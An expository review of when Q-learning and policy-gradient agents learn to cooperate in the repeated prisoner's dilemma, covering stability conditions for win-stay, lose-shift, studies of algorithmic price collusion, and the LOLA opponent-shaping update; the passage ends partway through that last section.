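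## How much must a learner value the future?

A learner that cooperates with a reciprocating opponent gives up T − R in the current round for higher payoffs later. With a discount factor of γ = 0, it would ignore those later payoffs and defect in every state, so reciprocity requires some weight on the future. But a high γ does not guarantee reciprocity, because always defect is a best reply to itself at every discount factor, and learners that keep exploring can drift into it from a cooperative pair of strategies.

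Meylahn and Schäfer argue that a pricing algorithm in a real market has to keep exploring, because demand and competitors change. They therefore keep the learning and exploration rates constant and measure cooperation by the share of time the learners spend in cooperative strategies. Most earlier studies of collusion between pricing algorithms reduced exploration to zero over time and measured how often the algorithms converged to cooperation.

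### The smallest gap

An ε-greedy learner changes its strategy only when the two Q-values in some state change order. Meylahn and Schäfer measure the stability of an equilibrium by the smallest gap, across all states, between the Q-values of the preferred action and the other action. If this gap is small, a few unusual rewards can reverse the learner's preference.

For win-stay, lose-shift without exploration, the gaps follow from one observation. If the learner takes the same action as the other player, both cooperate in the next round, and if it doesn't, both defect. Matching the other player is therefore worth γ(R − P) in the next round. After CC or DD the other player cooperates, and the learner has to forgo T − R to match it. After CD or DC the other player defects, and matching it also saves the learner P − S. The gaps are

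after CC or DD: γ(R − P) − (T − R)

after CD or DC: γ(R − P) + (P − S)

The first is always smaller. Under always defect, nothing the learner does changes the other player's next action, so the gap is P − S in every state and does not depend on γ. Win-stay, lose-shift has the larger smallest gap if

γ > (T − R + P − S)/(R − P)

(Meylahn and Schäfer scale all rewards by 1 − γ. Their appendix omits this factor from both gaps, but it cancels in the comparison.)

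Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when its smallest gap is positive, which requires γ > (T − R)/(R − P). The stability boundary is higher by (P − S)/(R − P). With the milder payoffs, the equilibrium threshold is 1/3 and the stability boundary is 2/3, so at γ = 0.5 the strategy is an equilibrium but less stable than always defect. With the standard payoffs, the stability boundary is 1.5, which no discount factor can reach.

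The next table shows the gaps for the milder payoffs without exploration.

| γ | Value of steady cooperation | Smallest gap, win-stay, lose-shift | Gap, always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 1.70 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 1.97 | 1 |

The gap for win-stay, lose-shift is at most 2R − T − P (2 here), because the punishment lasts only one round. Once a learner gives the next round almost full weight, more patience adds almost nothing to the gap. With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, the boundary is below 1 only if R is above 3.5. By contrast, Schaefer's rule for when cooperation emerges uses the combined weight of all later rounds, γ/(1 − γ), which rises from 1 at γ = 0.5 to 99 at γ = 0.99.

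Grim trigger punishes forever, so its gap after mutual cooperation grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Its smallest gap stays bounded, because after any other outcome the learner's preference for defection comes from the same P − S as under always defect. When learners explore, patience reduces this gap, because a patient learner values the chance of restoring cooperation more. With the standard payoffs and ε = 0.1, grim trigger's smallest gap is 0.54 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 0.95, compared with 1.05 for always defect. Above about γ = 0.97, cooperating after a breakdown becomes the better action, so grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium and very patient learners have no reciprocal equilibrium left under these payoffs.

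### The boundary with exploration

Exploration weakens the link between an action and its consequences, so cooperation requires more patience. Meylahn and Schäfer's full condition is

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε) · [2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

For the milder payoffs, the right-hand side simplifies to 2/((1 − ε)(3 − 4ε)). The table compares it with the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium at all.

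| ε | Equilibrium, milder payoffs | More stable than always defect, milder payoffs | More stable than always defect, standard payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | γ > 0.33 | γ > 0.67 | Never (1.50) |
| 0.1 | γ > 0.43 | γ > 0.85 | Never (2.02) |
| 0.2 | γ > 0.57 | Never (1.14) | Never (2.88) |

With the milder payoffs and γ = 0.9, win-stay, lose-shift is more stable than always defect up to an exploration rate of about 0.12. Above about 0.16, always defect is more stable at every discount factor.

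The learning rate does not appear in the formula. Stability depends on both the size of the gap and how strongly the Q-values fluctuate, but Meylahn and Schäfer compare only the gaps. They justify this by pointing out that the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the fluctuations also depend on the rewards.

The fluctuations can differ a great deal. At γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the milder payoffs give similar smallest gaps, 1.1 for win-stay, lose-shift and 1.0 for always defect. Under win-stay, lose-shift, two accidental defections in a row can reverse a learner's preference after CC, and the probability of two in a row is one in 400. Under always defect, a learner comes to prefer cooperation in some state only after it tries cooperating there about three times and meets accidental cooperation each time. The probability of meeting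 it three times in a row is one in 8,000, and the learner tries cooperating in only 5% of its visits to the state. Both kinds of reversal are often brief, so these probabilities do not translate directly into shares of time. But they suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is less robust than the gap alone implies.

### How well the boundary predicts behaviour

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 parameter combinations. They fixed T = 1 and S = 0, and varied R from 0.525 to 0.975 and P from 0.025 to 0.5. The discount factor was 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, and the learning and exploration rates were each 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. For each combination they ran ten pairs of learners for 200 million rounds. Some pairs started with all Q-values at the highest or the lowest payoff, some at the correct values for one of the three equilibria, and the rest at random values.

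They tracked the time both players spent using each of five strategies: always defect, grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift, always cooperate, and a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. The last two are not equilibria, but each is a best reply to some other strategy, and both were common when R was close to T. Together the five accounted for 77% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the learning and exploration rates.

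To score the predictions, Meylahn and Schäfer used the macro F1 score. For each of the two outcomes, cooperation and defection, an F1 score combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of actual cases that the formula found. The macro score is the average of the two. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The result depended on what counted as cooperation:

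| A combination counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies take up more than half of the tracked time | 0.91–0.92 |
| Both players defect in less than half of all rounds | About 0.95 |
| Both players cooperate in at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
| Both cooperate more than half as often as two win-stay, lose-shift players would | 0.7–0.9 |

The first test counts grim trigger as defection because two grim-trigger players who keep exploring mostly defect on each other. The scores under the second and third tests differ so much because learners near the boundary, on its cooperative side, spend a considerable share of rounds with one player defecting and the other cooperating. The two players defect about equally often in these rounds, and the average of T and S is at least as high as P in every game on the grid, so their average payoff is no lower than under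 mutual defection, even though they are not cooperating steadily. The formula predicts when mutual defection stops dominating, but it is a much weaker guide to when mutual cooperation takes over.

The fourth test requires only 50% cooperation, to allow for exploration. At ε = 0.2, even two win-stay, lose-shift players cooperate in just about 67% of rounds, which leaves a small margin of about 17 percentage points for defection from other causes.

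Moving the boundary to higher or lower values of R, P or γ generally lowered the score, which is good evidence that the formula puts it in roughly the right place. The fit got worse at higher γ and at lower learning and exploration rates. The score on the first test fell to 0.85 with both rates at 0.05, and to 0.82 with both at 0.025, possibly because starting values still influenced the learners.

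The standard and milder payoffs both appear on the grid when divided by 5. For both, the formula predicts that defection dominates at every combination of γ and ε that Meylahn and Schäfer simulated. The case closest to the boundary is the milder game at γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, where the boundary is γ = 0.855. The formula favours win-stay, lose-shift in that game at γ = 0.9, which is outside the simulated range.

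### Proof, conjecture and heuristic

Meylahn and Schäfer prove only that learners keep returning to every pair of best-reply strategies, and this result relies on exploration. Over any finite number of rounds, B's random moves have a positive probability of making B look as if it were playing any given one of the sixteen strategies. If this lasts long enough, A learns the best reply to that strategy, and B can learn a best reply in the same way. However small the probability, this will happen infinitely often in an endless game.

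The proof also requires a learning rate low enough for A's estimates to come close enough to the correct values. With the milder payoffs, the paper's formula puts the upper limit on this rate below 0.000003 at every discount factor that Meylahn and Schäfer simulated. Their simulations used rates of at least 0.1, so the theorem does not cover them, although its condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

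Starting values may eventually stop mattering, but this is still a conjecture. Meylahn and Schäfer sketch a proof, but it depends on a continuity property of the learning process that they could not verify. Their simulations are consistent with the conjecture.

The stability boundary is a heuristic. Its derivation starts by assuming that learners spend all their time in the three equilibria, which Meylahn and Schäfer say is not true of their learners. The evidence for the boundary is its success in the simulations.

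### What patience costs

Raising γ makes the Q-values larger but does not widen the gaps between them much. With the milder payoffs, a win-stay, lose-shift player at γ = 0.9 has to detect a difference of 1.7 between values of about 40. At γ = 0.99, the difference is 1.97 and the values are about 400. The learner therefore needs far greater relative accuracy to rank the two actions correctly.

A higher γ also means that a learner takes longer to reach any given accuracy. While two players cooperate in every round, each learner moves its value for cooperating after CC towards R plus γ times that value. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α + αγ. At a learning rate of α = 0.1, the error halves in about 14 rounds at γ = 0.5, 69 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 693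 rounds at γ = 0.99.

The estimates also become noisier. Meylahn and Schäfer cite earlier work showing that the variance of the estimates grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is one reason their simulations stop at γ = 0.85. The other is that pairs with patient learners often kept switching between long spells of different strategies, so 200 million rounds were too few to measure reliably how much time they spent on each. The error bound in their proof contains a term proportional to γ/(1 − γ) that more rounds of learning cannot remove. A lower learning rate reduces this term but makes learning even slower. Barfuss and Meylahn also report a trade-off between making cooperation likely and reaching it in a reasonable time.

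Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, calculated that a single Q-learner in an unchanging environment needs a number of samples that grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, to bring every Q-value within a given distance of its correct value. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000. They also constructed a problem in which Q-learning needs that many samples. It has four states and two actions, like the table of a memory-one learner, but it is not a prisoner's dilemma.

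The learner needs this much experience partly because its update takes the maximum of its value estimates. When two estimates are noisy, the higher one is more likely to be too high, so the learner tends to overestimate the value of the next state. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the experience needed grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. These are worst-case results, and two learners in the prisoner's dilemma may need less experience. But each has to gather that experience before the other changes its strategy.

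### Patience and the speed of learning

Ding and colleagues mapped how cooperation depends on γ and α together. Their learners had separate tables, one round of memory and initial Q-values near zero. The payoffs were T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, so the gain from defecting on a cooperator was a fifth of R − P, compared with a third in the milder example. The exploration rate was 0.1 at first and then 0.01. The map shows averages over 50 runs, measured over millions of rounds after the first four million, and has three regions:

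| Learning rate | Discount factor | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Mostly mutual cooperation, with win-stay, lose-shift |
| Low | Low | Some cooperation, alternating with mutual defection |
| High | Low or moderate | Always defect |

Ding and colleagues derived two conditions for the cooperative region and report that they match the simulations well. With these payoffs, γ must be above about 0.57 and α must be below 0.2/(1.2 − γ²). The limit on α rises from about 0.24 at γ = 0.6 to about 0.51 at γ = 0.9, so more patient learners can cooperate at higher learning rates.

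The condition on γ comes from a choice a learner faces after the other player has exploited it. It can punish by defecting for one round, after which both cooperate, or it can cooperate at once and let the other player exploit it every second round. Punishing earns less now but more later, so learners with a γ below 0.57 prefer to tolerate the exploitation. Ding and colleagues found such pairs near the edge of the cooperative region, where one player kept cooperating while the other alternated between cooperation and defection. They describe this tolerance as a warning sign that cooperation is about to break down. Almost everywhere else on the map, the two players earned about the same.

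The condition on α is less convincing as an explanation. It gives the learning rate at which one round of punishment lowers the exploiter's value for defection to its value for cooperation. Above that rate, a single punishment would make the exploiter return to cooperation, which should help cooperation. In the simulations, cooperation instead occurs below that rate, although the formula may still fit the edge of the cooperative region.

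Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, summarise the map as showing that cooperation emerges when players value past experience and take a long-term view. They call the cooperation among slow but short-sighted learners moderate, while the original paper calls it low. In one of the original examples of such learners, γ is 0.1. With these payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if γ is above about 0.17, and win-stay, lose-shift only if it is above 0.2. The learners still cooperated some of the time, so their cooperation cannot rest on a stable threat of punishment.

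For the payoffs in the map, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives a stability boundary of about 0.41, lower than the 0.57 of Ding and colleagues. The two papers' results on the learning rate differ less than their formulas do, because Meylahn and Schäfer used no rate above 0.2, and in the map rates that low meet the condition on α wherever γ is high enough for cooperation. Some of the remaining difference may come from starting values, because Ding and colleagues' exploration rate was only 0.01.

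Experiments with larger groups mostly show the same pattern. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), players decide whether to contribute to a common pool, and cooperation emerges only if α is small and γ is large. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports the same for learners that receive feedback about reputation. But in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), rewards combine payoff and reputation, and cooperation is highest at an intermediate γ. As γ approaches 1, expectations about the distant future outweigh the immediate benefit of a good reputation, and clusters of cooperators stop growing.

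## When do ordinary Q-learners cooperate?

Many pairs of Q-learners cooperate without any change to the learning rule or the rewards. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two players sharing a Q-table can learn to cooperate, and Barfuss and Meylahn found cooperation in most of their simulated pairs of separate learners. In both studies, the extra reward for defecting on a cooperator is small compared with the reward lost when both players defect instead of cooperating. Economists have found similar behaviour in pricing algorithms, where cooperation means higher prices for customers.

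### A game with little temptation

Bertrand and colleagues show how players that start by defecting in every state can learn win-stay, lose-shift. Their examples use the investment game with g = 1.8, in which T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 0.2 but loses eight times as much, 1.6, in the round of punishment that follows. With the milder payoffs the loss is three times the gain, and with the standard payoffs the two are equal. If the investment game's payoffs were rescaled so that T was 5 and S was 0, as in both running examples, R would be 4.5 and P would be 0.5.

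With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is a fixed point at any γ above 0.125. It is also more stable than always defect, by Meylahn and Schäfer's measure, once γ passes 0.25. The examples use γ = 0.6, so the game strongly favours cooperation before learning begins.

### From defection to win-stay, lose-shift

The simpler of the two theorems assumes that nobody explores. Both players read their actions from one table, which at first ranks defection higher in every state, and they have just defected on each other. At γ = 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) = 6.5. The theorem requires starting values that fit around these numbers:

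- The value of cooperating after DD is between 5 and 6.5.
- The value of cooperating after CC is between 6.5 and 9, and higher than the value of defecting after DD.

These values are optimistic because they exceed what a player earns while both defect. The next table follows one example with α = 0.1.

| | Play | DD: Q(C) | DD: Q(D) | CC: Q(C) | CC: Q(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6.00 | 7.00 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
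| After round 17 | Both defect every round | 6.00 | Just under 6.00 | 7.50 | 8.00 |
| After round 23 | CC and DD in turn | 6.61 | Just under 6.00 | 7.50 | 7.42 |
| Later | Both cooperate every round | 6.76 | Just under 6.00 | Rises to 9 | 7.42 |

In the first phase, both learners defect, and each payoff of 2 lowers the value of defecting after DD towards 5. The value of cooperating after DD stays at 6 because neither learner tries it. After 17 rounds, cooperating has the higher value.

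The policy in the table is now lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after everything else. Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Defecting after CC brings a payoff of 2 and leads back to DD, so its value gradually falls towards 6.5. In this example, it takes three defections to fall below 7.5, the unchanged value of cooperating after CC.

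From then on both players cooperate after CC and after DD, which is the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. The value of cooperating after CC climbs to 9 while the value of defecting stays at 7.42, so the policy no longer changes. Bertrand and colleagues show that the length of each phase is proportional to 1/α. In further runs with g from 1.75 to 1.9, the players reached cooperation sooner when g was higher.

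The lower limits on the starting values are essential for sustained cooperation. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection (DD) starts at 4.9, the value of defecting never falls below it and both players defect forever. The same happens if all values start at zero and the players break ties in favour of defection. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation (CC) starts at 6, the players stay with lose-shift, cooperate only every second round and earn an average of 2.8.

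The upper limit of 9 matters less because, by the update rule, a value above 9 for cooperating after CC only delays win-stay, lose-shift. That value falls towards 9, and the players go back to defecting after CC whenever it drops below the value of defection. Each such defection gives a reward of 2 and lowers defection's value further, until it too is below 9 and cooperation keeps the higher value. However, Bertrand and colleagues show example runs in which breaking any one condition keeps the players from win-stay, lose-shift.

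### What the players never find out

T and S do not appear in the theorem's conditions because neither payoff ever occurs. Two players who share a table and never explore always make the same move as each other after CC or DD, so they receive only R or P. They learn that mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection, but never discover that defecting alone would yield even more in that round.

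The same process would therefore work with the standard payoffs, even though win-stay, lose-shift is not a best reply to itself at any γ with those payoffs. At γ = 0.9, the players would reach this strategy and keep playing it if their Q-values for cooperating were between 10 and 19.5 after DD and between 19.5 and 30 after CC. Bertrand and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that γ is high enough for the strategy to be a fixed point.

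The players also do not learn the punishment that makes win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium. The final policy defects after CD and DC because the initial policy defected everywhere and play never reached those states.

Without exploration, two separate learners with identical starting values would always act the same way, because their updates would be identical. A small difference between their tables is enough to break this symmetry. Suppose B's value for cooperating after DD starts at 5.9 instead of 6. A then switches to cooperation three rounds before B would, and earns 1.8 in the first of these rounds. B earns 3.8, and if its value for defecting after DC is 7, its value for defecting after DD rises from 6.0 to 6.2, which moves B further from switching to cooperation.

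Exploration breaks the symmetry too, because the two players explore independently, so the second theorem still depends on the shared table.

### Adding exploration

The second theorem allows exploration at a low rate. If α and ε are small enough, the shared table reaches a cooperative policy with probability arbitrarily close to 1, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. The proof bounds how many exploratory moves are likely in that time and how far each can shift a Q-value, which is at most 5α per update with these payoffs. If the exploratory moves are few enough, the other entries stay close to their starting values and the phases occur in the same order. The initial preference for defecting after CD and DC again persists.

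This theorem's conclusion is slightly weaker than the first's, because the cooperative policy may be lose-shift instead of win-stay, lose-shift, and two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the players keep such a policy once they reach it.

Simulations by Bertrand and colleagues are consistent with this. They ran each setting 100 times, always with optimistic starting values. Lowering the learning rate α or the exploration rate ε made cooperation more likely, and no run reached cooperation when each player took the non-greedy action 20% of the time.

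When the starting values can't be set directly, Bertrand and colleagues suggest training against random play first. In the example game, this gives values of 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every state. The value for cooperating is above the limit of 6.5 for cooperating after DD, but at α = 0.1 and without further exploration, the update rule still leads to win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds. Two separate learners that start from random play mostly end up defecting.

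Bertrand and colleagues provide better evidence that players can learn to punish. They trained a deep Q-network in self-play, starting from always defect. Across several runs, it first began to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC, and returned to defecting after CD only around iteration 6,000. It therefore relearned this punishment rather than simply inheriting it from its starting policy. However, both players still acted from the same network, in the same game with little temptation to defect.

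### Two separate learners

Barfuss and Meylahn gave each learner its own Q-table, with one round of memory and random starting values. They set R = 1 and P = 0 and studied two games, one with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the other with T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. The temptation in the milder example, relative to R − P, falls between the temptations in these two games. They simulated 1,000 pairs playing the first game, with updates after every round, α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.98, and the learners ended up cooperating almost all the time.

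To find out what produced this, Barfuss and Meylahn varied how much chance entered the learning. Their learners average the experiences of K rounds before each update, so K = 1 is ordinary learning. An infinite K removes all chance after the start, because each average then equals its expected value. These idealised learners reached win-stay, lose-shift from at most 40–50% of starting points. With K = 4,096 in the first game and 2,048 in the second, the share rose above 80%.

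These batch learners used α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. At a learning rate that high, the idealised learners ended up always defecting from more than half of their starting points, so chance made an even bigger difference than the two percentages suggest. The batch learners took on the order of 100,000 rounds, or a few dozen updates, to reach high cooperation, while learners that updated after every round took about ten times as many rounds.

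Besides chance, the comparison also changes which entries are updated. Idealised learners update all eight at every step, whereas a finite batch has data only for the situations that occurred in it. Some of the difference could come from this uneven updating, which also sustains cooperation among learners without memory.

### Why chance dislodges defection

During training, the share of pairs at win-stay, lose-shift kept growing, while the shares at always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that win-stay, lose-shift withstands random fluctuations better than the other two, but they have no formal theory of this.

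Two learners whose greedy policy is to always defect, exploring at ε = 0.1, are in state CC in 0.25% of rounds. This is about ten rounds in a batch of 4,096, and each learner cooperates in 5% of them, or about once every two batches. Its estimate of the value of cooperating after CC therefore often depends on a single experience. Usually the other player defects and the estimate stays low, but occasionally both cooperate by chance and both receive a reward of 1.

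If neither learner has another trial of this kind in the batch, that one payoff determines the update for both. In the first game, with α = 0.3 and otherwise correct values, that payoff is enough to make both learners prefer cooperation after CC. They change together, although they have separate tables, because the same round was lucky for both. This should happen about once in 100 batches, or every 400,000 rounds, and could never happen with exact averages.

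Both learners are then playing grim trigger. According to the formula in Barfuss and Meylahn, grim trigger is an equilibrium at ε = 0.1 only if γ is below about 0.90 in the first game and 0.93 in the second. At γ = 0.99, the learners value future rewards enough that cooperating after DD becomes the better action, because it may restore mutual cooperation. They visit DD more than any other state, so they probably change their response there first. That change turns grim trigger into win-stay, lose-shift.

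A pair that plays win-stay, lose-shift visits every state more often than a defecting pair visits CC. Even the least tested entry, cooperating after CD or after DC, is tried about ten times per batch, so one unusual round has much less effect. This difference would explain why pairs accumulate at win-stay, lose-shift, but the route through grim trigger is inferred from the payoffs and formulas and was not traced in the simulations.

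### Which settings work

Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the simulation with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and a range of learning and exploration rates, all at γ = 0.99. In a large proportion of the settings, nearly all pairs were playing win-stay, lose-shift after two million rounds. Cooperation was low at an exploration rate of 0.3 and took longer to develop at 0.03. Higher learning rates made cooperation develop faster but sometimes lowered its final level. Learning and exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2 with batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds gave the best combination of speed and cooperation.

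The payoffs and exploration rates account for much of the apparent conflict between studies of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Study | (T − R)/(R − P) | γ | ε | Tables | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Separate | Always defect |
| Barfuss and Meylahn, batches | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.1 | Separate | Over 80% win-stay, lose-shift |
| Ding and colleagues, slow learners | 0.2 | Above 0.57 | 0.1, then 0.01 | Separate | Mostly cooperation |
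| Bertrand and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.6 | Low | Shared | Win-stay, lose-shift |

The ratio in the second column is also the minimum discount factor γ for win-stay, lose-shift without exploration. No γ below 1 is high enough for the standard payoffs, so the high cooperation in the other rows is weak evidence about that game. The milder payoffs easily meet the condition at γ = 0.99. A lone cooperator does somewhat worse under them than in the two games of Barfuss and Meylahn, which makes the first lucky switch harder, so a share of 80% there is plausible but untested.

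### Algorithms that set prices

When two shops sell similar products, keeping the price high is a form of cooperation and undercutting the other shop is defection. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let independent Q-learners set prices in a simulated market of this kind. The algorithms could not communicate, had no prior information about the market and based their prices on a limited number of past rounds. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, each of which ran until the algorithms' behaviour had settled.

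Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level but far above the level at which each firm would maximise its profit in a single round. The effect weakened with more competitors but was still substantial with three or four firms, and it persisted when the firms differed or the market changed randomly.

Collusion in the economists' sense requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable, so high prices alone don't establish it. An algorithm may charge too much because it has never learned that a lower price would earn more. The 2020 paper cites earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted their output even more than those that could have punished each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the strategies as well as the prices. Their algorithms punished a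 price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to the old prices. This pattern resembles win-stay, lose-shift more than grim trigger.

### Learned punishment or poor exploration?

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that such results require sophisticated algorithms. They simulated a few simple learners trading a storable good and applied the model to battery operation. These learners also quickly reached what looked like collusion, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could be the cause. In the pricing experiments, exploration falls to zero, and an algorithm that stops exploring too early may keep its price high only because it has not tried undercutting often enough.

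In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) tested when Q-learners cooperate by simulating two firms with a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting. One group of algorithms started from neutral Q-values and explored at random, at a rate that fell from 100% towards zero. The other group never explored at random and started from Q-values higher than any return the market could deliver. These algorithms still tried different prices, because each price they tried earned less than its Q-value predicted, which lowered that value and led them to try another.

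| Algorithms | Random exploration | Optimistic starting values |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost | Well above cost |
| One round of memory, γ near 0 | Competitive prices | High prices |
| One round of memory, high γ | Over 80% of monopoly profits | High prices |

Threats can't sustain high prices between algorithms that have no memory or give no weight to future profits, so the high prices in the first two rows of the last column must be mistakes. The 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues calls them spurious collusion. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival punished the cut if the pair was patient and had learned through random exploration, but not in the two cases of spurious collusion.

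This is a good answer to the claim that fading exploration produces high prices by itself, since the memoryless algorithms also stopped exploring and still ended up pricing close to cost. But it does not show that every exploration schedule keeps prices low. The same paper suggests that Waltman and Kaymak's algorithms colluded spuriously because their randomness faded too fast for them to learn. Both sides accept that too little exploration can raise prices, so the remaining question is whether a given experiment had enough.

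The result is also relevant to the proof for shared-table self-play. That proof relies on optimistic starting values, and Calvano and colleagues cite a textbook that warns against using them when the environment keeps changing, as it does when the other player learns. But the proof assumes a γ at which win-stay, lose-shift is a best reply to itself. If one player defected once after training, both would defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, leaving the defector worse off. The cooperation would therefore pass the punishment test, even where the punishment came from the starting table.

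Another objection concerns time and coordination. *Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of Q-learning in pricing, finds that the algorithms learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. It adds that the experiments commit all firms to the same algorithm, settings and starting time, although the first alternative pricing rule the paper tried earned more. It argues that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. The 2020 experiments did need hundreds of thousands of rounds. Calvano and colleagues left the question of speed open but noted that prices began to rise much earlier. Their 2023 paper cites work by Frick in which actor–critic algorithms learned to collude much faster.

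### Who would choose these settings?

All of these experiments fix the learning parameters in advance, usually at the same values for both players. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* examines which values two competing designers would choose. Carissimo and colleagues gave each designer ten possible values for each of α, ε and γ, which makes 1,000 algorithms per designer and a million pairs. Each pair played a pricing game with seven possible prices in 40 runs of 40,000 rounds. Each algorithm saw only its rival's last price. Its designer's payoff was the average profit over the whole period, so any profit lost to exploration lowered the payoff.

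In the one equilibrium found, both designers choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and γ = 0.22, and prices stay only slightly above the competitive level. Although the designers care equally about profit in every round, they do best with algorithms that hardly look ahead. With the same γ in the prisoner's dilemma with the milder payoffs, neither grim trigger nor win-stay, lose-shift would be a fixed point, because even without exploration they need γ above 1/4 and 1/3 respectively.

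Designers could earn more by coordinating, but the best pairs of algorithms are unequal. One algorithm learns fast, explores often and gives future profits a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little and gives them little weight. The slow learner earns more, so each designer would want the other to supply the fast one. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices require designers to collude over the parameters, which they call orchestration.

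That conclusion depends on counting profits made during learning. A firm that first trained its algorithm in a simulator could explore without losing profits, but its real rival might behave differently from the simulated one. The parameter grid also includes only constant exploration rates, so it doesn't directly compare them with the declining rates used in the earlier pricing experiments.

Designers have similar reasons to choose differently from each other in other games. In the route-choice game of *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, low learning or exploration rates are the best response to a population with high ones, and high rates are the best response to a population with low ones. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which lets firms choose among pricing strategies and learning rates, found that a higher learning rate tended to benefit the opponent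 more, even where the learner's own gain was about the same. So a firm that adopted a fast learner to make cooperation possible would give much of the benefit to its competitor.

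## Does it help to account for the other agent's learning?

An independent learner adapts to the other player's current strategy and ignores its own influence on what that player learns next. Some algorithms account for this influence, an approach now called opponent shaping. Two agents that both use opponent shaping often learn to reciprocate in games where independent learners defect. But an agent that uses it against an independent learner can learn to exploit that learner.

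### What an ordinary gradient leaves out

Most of this work uses policy-gradient learners, which adjust their probabilities of cooperating directly instead of comparing Q-values. With one round of memory, such a learner has five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Let a stand for learner A's parameters, b for B's, and V_A(a, b) for A's expected discounted payoff. An ordinary learner estimates how V_A changes with its own parameters and takes a small step, of size δ, in the direction that increases it:

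a ← a + δ · ∂V_A/∂a

This derivative treats b as fixed. It does include B's reactions under B's current strategy, such as a tit-for-tat player's retaliation in the next round. But B is about to change that strategy by a step of its own:

Δb = η · ∂V_B/∂b

B's step depends on a, because A's strategy determines whether B earns more by cooperating or by defecting. A change in a therefore affects A's payoff both directly and through what B learns, but the ordinary gradient includes only the direct effect.

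### The term that LOLA adds

The method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, known as LOLA, maximises A's payoff after B's next step, V_A(a, b + Δb). If that step is small, this payoff is approximately

V_A(a, b) + Δb · ∂V_A/∂b

Substituting B's step and differentiating with respect to a gives the LOLA update:

a ← a + δ · [∂V_A/∂a + η · ∂V_A/∂b · ∂²V_B/∂a∂b]

The derivation ignores that ∂V_A/∂b also varies with a. The added term is the product of ∂V_A/∂b, which measures how much A gains if B changes its behaviour, and ∂²V_B/∂a∂b, which measures how much A's strategy changes B's incentive to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains when B cooperates more, so the term moves A towards strategies that make cooperation more profitable for B, which means cooperating after B has cooperated and defecting after B has defected.

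Suppose that, with the standard payoffs and γ = 0.9, B cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round, regardless of earlier play, and A cooperates half the time after either action by B. If discounted totals are multiplied by 1 − γ, the derivative of B's payoff with respect to its probability of cooperating is −1.5, so B learns to defect. If A instead cooperated 75% of the time after B cooperated and 25% after B defected, A would cooperate just as often and earn just as much, but the derivative would be +0.075, so B would start learning to cooperate.

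This change leaves A's current payoff the same, so an ordinary learner has no reason to make it. The table shows how strongly each rule pushes A's two probabilities up or down from their starting value of one half.

| Assumed step size of B (η) | Cooperating after B cooperated | Cooperating after B defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary learner) | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.04 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| 0.2 | +1.2 | −3.2 |

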